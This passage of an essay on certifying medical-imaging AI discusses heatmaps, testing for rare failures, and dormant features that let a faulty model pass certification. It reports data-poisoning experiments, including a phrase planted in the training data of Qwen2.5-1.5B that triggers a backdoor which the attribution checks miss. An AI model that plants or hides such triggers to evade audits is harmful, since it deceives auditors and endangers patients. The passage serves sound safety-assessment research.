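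The performance test doesn't need this conversion, because it counts the errors the certificate is about. But it depends on comparing the AI's answers with reference diagnoses, which can also be wrong, especially if a program extracted them from radiology reports.

### Explanation and interpretation

In *Certifiable AI*, Landgrebe (2022) goes further and objects on philosophical grounds that heatmaps don't explain anything. He defines an explanation as a causal understanding of how a model produces its output, like the one Maxwell's equations give of electromagnetic fields. An interpretation, in his account, only lets people experience a subjective meaning. His example is a sermon, from which members of a congregation may take a similar meaning because they share a background. He holds that a network's millions of interacting parameters rule out an explanation, and that heatmaps offer an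 interpretation at best.

If two inspectors judge a heatmap by eye and agree that it looks right, they may agree because they had the same training, so their agreement isn't evidence that the network works as they imagine.

But Landgrebe sets a higher standard for explanations than a certificate requires. An assessor can test whether the hospital's label affects the pneumonia score by swapping labels, without understanding the rest of the network. He also reports that heatmaps exposed the model that recognised horses by a tag (he calls it a neural network, but it was the Fisher vector classifier). People first noticed the tag's role by looking at the heatmaps, and the researchers then established the causal link by altering the photographs. An interpretation can therefore be a good starting point for an experiment.

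Landgrebe would certify systems whose last steps follow fixed rules. In his example, an electricity company's chatbot translates a customer's message into logical formulas. A theorem prover checks whether these match a known request, such as cancelling a contract, and a set of rules then carries out the request. If there is no match, the message goes to a person. Engineers can specify and test these last steps much like ordinary software.

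The guarantee holds only if the translation is correct, as he acknowledges. In an X-ray system, the corresponding step, from pixels to findings, is where nearly all the difficulty lies. A rule that reports pneumonia whenever the score exceeds 0.5 is deterministic, but it doesn't make the score more reliable. The proposal suits tasks that, unlike reading X-rays, consist mostly of following explicit rules.

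### Failures too rare to test for

Random testing requires many cases when the acceptable failure rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need about $3/p$ cases without a failure: 300 for a limit of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes as its model the aviation rules, which allow a safety-critical function such as flight control a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per hour. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

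Levy and Perl propose a test that needs fewer cases. A public authority first fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. The testing software takes an input, adds small random disturbances and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. It transforms these values if necessary, fits a normal distribution to them and calculates how often a disturbance would push a wrong answer over a threshold. This can produce an estimate even for failures that never occurred in the sample. The tester doesn't need access to the network's internals.

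On networks small enough for exact calculation, the estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. This accuracy is encouraging when the limit on failures is a few percent. But for very rare failures, the estimate depends almost entirely on the far end of the fitted normal curve, and Levy and Perl note that the normal distribution doesn't fit every kind of input.

Small random disturbances also represent noise in the image, not a new hospital's label, and the method excludes deliberate attacks. Nessler and colleagues admit a similar limit: random cases don't measure the risk from attacks, because an attacker chooses inputs outside the normal domain. They also describe differences between the data in use and the data used to develop the model as an unsolved problem for certification.

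### A faulty model that passes every test

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that some faults can't show up in any test that relies only on the inputs, the right answers and the model's outputs, however many cases it includes. According to its theorem, two models can match on every figure that a tester can calculate from these during certification, although one of them will do much worse in use. Those figures include accuracy and calibration, which measures whether, say, 70% of the chest X-rays with a score of 0.7 really show pneumonia.

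The proof relies on a dormant feature, one that is zero in every certification case. Let $x_1$ be the strength of an opacity and $v$ a marker that appears on none of the certification films. The sound and the faulty model are

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad f'(x) = x_1 + 5v$$

On a film with $x_1 = 0.8$ and $v = 0$, both give a score of 0.8. They agree on every other certification film too, so testing more films can't separate them. These are the attributions for the faulty model on that film:

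| Method | $x_1$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 0.8 | 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing a feature with zero | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose a hospital starts using the marker after certification. Then $v = 1$, and the same patient's score jumps from 0.8 to 5.8. Of the four methods, only the gradient gave any warning. The other three correctly show that the marker contributed nothing to the original film's score. Grad-CAM would presumably give no warning either, because a feature map that responds only to the marker is all zeros when the marker is absent.

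Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on a small simulated model, to which they added a feature that was always zero in the certification data. The sound and faulty versions were both 82.4% accurate on those data. Once the feature became active, the faulty version's accuracy fell to 40.9%. Even if the feature is not always zero but varies slightly during certification, the two models' test results differ only slightly.

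### What the theorem supports

The explanation in the theorem isn't a heatmap that somebody judges by eye. Shakhovska and colleagues average the size of the gradient for each feature over a set of reference cases, which gives one profile for the whole model. They then compare this profile with a trusted one by the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, the profiles are $(1, 5)$ for the faulty model and $(1, 0)$ for the sound one, so the fidelity is

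$$F = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.20$$

The researchers require at least 0.80 in their experiments, so the faulty model would fail. The theorem therefore supports a numerical comparison of gradient profiles, but not the 300 plausible heatmaps in the manufacturer's file. The example also shows that several common methods wouldn't have revealed the fault.

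The comparison works only with a trusted reference profile, which here came from the sound model. If the manufacturer had only the faulty model and took the reference profile from it, the fidelity would be a perfect 1. Assessors looking for unknown spurious cues have the same difficulty.

A slightly different faulty model also escapes the gradient:

$$f''(x) = x_1 + 10\,\max(0,\; v - 0.5)$$

With $v = 0$, the second term is flat, so the gradient for $v$ is 0 and all four methods show nothing. With $v = 1$, the score is again 5.8. Networks with ReLU units are built from pieces of this shape, so the case is plausible. A gradient profile can reveal the fault only if $v$ is above 0.5 in some of the reference cases. The formal definition in the proof does require reference cases in which every feature can vary, but anyone who has an input with the marker can see the score jump simply by running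 the model on it.

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that certification against such faults requires access to the model's internals, and that a manufacturer who sells access only through an online interface would have to open the model to an auditor. But the theorem assumes that the tester sees only the outputs on certification cases. A tester who can choose other inputs can set $v$ to 1. They can also set it to 0.01, see the score of $f'$ rise by 0.05, and recover the gradient of 5 without seeing the network's weights. Swapping hospital labels is a test of this kind.

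Access to the internals still helps, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value at once, while a tester who can only choose inputs has to think of the marker first or try the values one by one. In a real network, though, the marker would be spread over many pixels of a speckled map, and someone would still have to recognise it.

### How likely such a model is

The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues say they don't claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature. In a linear model like $f'$, training can't build up a weight for a feature that is zero in every training case, because the feature never affects the training error. The marker must therefore have been present in the training data and absent from the certification data. This could happen if the manufacturer trained the classifier at a hospital that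 used the marker and an assessor tested it elsewhere, or if someone planted the marker in the training data.

Supporters of random testing have a good reply to the first possibility. If the certificate is meant to cover hospitals that use the marker, their films belong in the domain being sampled. Even if only 1% of films have the marker, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If those hospitals are outside the domain, the certificate doesn't apply to them.

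The disagreement is therefore about changes that nobody notices. A hospital may buy new electrodes or change its labels without asking whether the certificate still applies. Random testing before certification does not protect against this. An explanation might, if it revealed in advance that the system depends on the electrodes or labels, but the evidence that it would is weak.

Shakhovska and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages labelled as widely forwarded, so the model learned to associate the phrase with that label. An attacker could then add the phrase to any message to change the prediction.

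| Share of those messages with the phrase | Accuracy | Change in gradient profile | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 0.098 | 27.9% |
| 35% | 78.5% | 0.120 | 76.8% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 0.177 | 88.4% |

Accuracy rose because the validation messages also contained the phrase, which made the task easier. Someone who watched only accuracy would have thought the model was improving. But the profile changed as the attack grew stronger, as the researchers had predicted.

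The explanation check contained a useful signal, but they had set the limit for an acceptable change at 0.20, so even the model under the strongest attack would have passed. In another of their experiments, a model without any planted phrase changed by 0.180 only because it had fewer training messages (2,400), so a change of this size doesn't show that anything is wrong.

It did worse with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers planted a phrase in 20% of one class of its training texts, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Neither the prediction check nor integrated gradients revealed the attack, because the researchers computed the attributions on texts that didn't contain the phrase. This is the same failure as in the $5v$ example. They report it as a limit of their approach.

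### What people who work on certification expect

Fresz and colleagues asked 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2024 whether explanations should be part of certification. One group expected explanations to have little influence. Its members thought that performance thresholds would matter more, or that explanations of complex systems would be too unreliable or complicated to use.

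The other group were mostly people who had used explanation methods successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects should be part of it even if nobody can score it. They too saw explanations as one tool among many, alongside testing and formal verification, and expected human inspectors to remain essential. Nearly all the interviewees doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

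Two of the experts raised a more basic problem. Certifiers normally check whether the manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but they assume the evidence is correct and have no established process for checking that. This works for most products, since a manufacturer who submits a false test report usually knows it's false. But a heatmap can be wrong without anyone knowing, because the attribution method may misrepresent the network. The file could then contain every document the standard requires and still mislead the certifier.

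Fresz and colleagues think that, with current methods, manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct. Without that guarantee, certifiers would have to examine how the manufacturer produced the explanations, which requires expertise that many of them may lack. Several interviewees' accounts of their own practice suggest that this examination would be worthwhile. Developers often choose SHAP because it's free and easy to use, although they know the criticisms of it and doubt its reliability.

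Another expert pointed out that software testers usually assume uniformity, meaning that if a program handles one case from a group of similar cases correctly, it will handle the rest correctly too. With learned models, it's hard to say which cases are similar in the relevant way, which is a problem for anyone who generalises from a handful of selected heatmaps. Random tests are less affected because they estimate an average over the domain and don't require the tester to sort cases into groups.

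The interviews show what these experts believe, not what works. The researchers recruited the experts through their own professional networks and argue that more interviews would have added little because the opinions converged. But opinions within one network may converge for other reasons.

In *AI Certification*, a later summary that adds a study of industrial companies, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude that certification will rely mainly on examining how developers build their systems. They don't expect explanations to settle whether a model is safe to use. Nessler and colleagues would object that even a careful process can produce a bad model, since training results are unpredictable. The companies' requests partly support this objection, because they included clearly defined performance thresholds as well as practical guidance.

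### A heatmap as one piece of evidence

The middle position is easiest to assess within a safety case, like the assurance argument for AI in vehicles. A heatmap in a safety case doesn't have to justify the certificate alone, but the manufacturer has to say which claim it supports.

| Claim about the pneumonia classifier | Main evidence | What heatmaps could add |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases in its domain | Test on random films | Nothing |
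| The hospital's label doesn't affect its score | Films with swapped labels | A reason to run this test |
| The developers searched for unknown spurious cues | Record of the search and its results | Part of the record, with follow-up tests |
| Radiologists catch its errors | Study of radiologists' decisions | Nothing, unless the study tests the heatmap as part of the display |

This use of heatmaps seems reasonable, and it fits how Delseny and colleagues divide the problem. They list explainability as one of seven main challenges for certifying machine learning, alongside others such as robustness, data quality and verifiability.

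Several weak pieces of evidence may seem to confirm each other when they all miss the same faults. Suppose a performance test and a set of heatmaps each miss half of all faults. If they miss faults independently, only a quarter of the faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, half get past both, and the heatmaps have added nothing. The manufacturer's 300 heatmaps would have this problem if they came from the same films as the performance test. If none of those films had the marker $v$, both the test and most kinds of heatmap would miss it.

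### What a certification file would need

Before heatmaps count as evidence for a claim about the network, the file needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "The network looks at the lungs" is too vague. A better claim would be that the hospital's label changes the pneumonia score by more than 0.05 on at most 2% of films in the domain. The manufacturer also has to say which result in the heatmaps would count against this. It could flag every film on which more than a tenth of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls on the label. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

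Before anyone sees the heatmaps, the manufacturer should specify the attribution method, including the baseline or layer, the output class and the treatment of positive and negative scores. The certification file should contain the raw scores and identify the exact version of the network. Nessler and colleagues point out that any update can make a model better or worse, so heatmaps of an earlier version don't support a certificate for an updated one.

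The assessor, not the manufacturer, should draw the films at random from the whole domain after training has finished. For this claim, the sample has to include films with labels in the same proportion as in actual use.

The file also needs a faithfulness test that measures how often the heatmaps reveal reliance on a label, which a general deletion-test score doesn't do. The manufacturer could train several copies of the classifier with a planted label cue and find the films on which swapping the label changes the classifier's score by more than 0.05. The share of these films on which the heatmaps flag the label is an estimate of $d$. Running the same check on copies that don't rely on the label would show how often the heatmaps flag it anyway.

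With a known $d$, the assessor can set a pass mark. If the heatmaps flag 80% of the affected films and none of the 300 random films, the limit for $q$ is 1.25%, which satisfies the claim of at most 2%. If they flag only 40% of the affected films, the limit is 2.5%, and the assessor would need about 375 random films with none flagged. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 already allows for interpretability analysis as a pass or fail criterion. The pass mark should come from trials with faulty models, because a number chosen without them can let through an obvious fault, as the limit of 0.20 did in the Telegram experiment.

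All this work is hard to justify for the hospital's label. If the assessor swaps the label on 150 random films and the score never changes by more than 0.05, that supports the 2% claim with 95% confidence, without any estimate of $d$. Heatmaps could be more useful for cues that nobody has thought of, but nobody can measure $d$ for those cues. The manufacturer can only plant many different cues, such as tags, electrodes, blur and changes in brightness, and report which ones the heatmaps revealed. The file should then claim only that a clean set of heatmaps is evidence against cues of those kinds.
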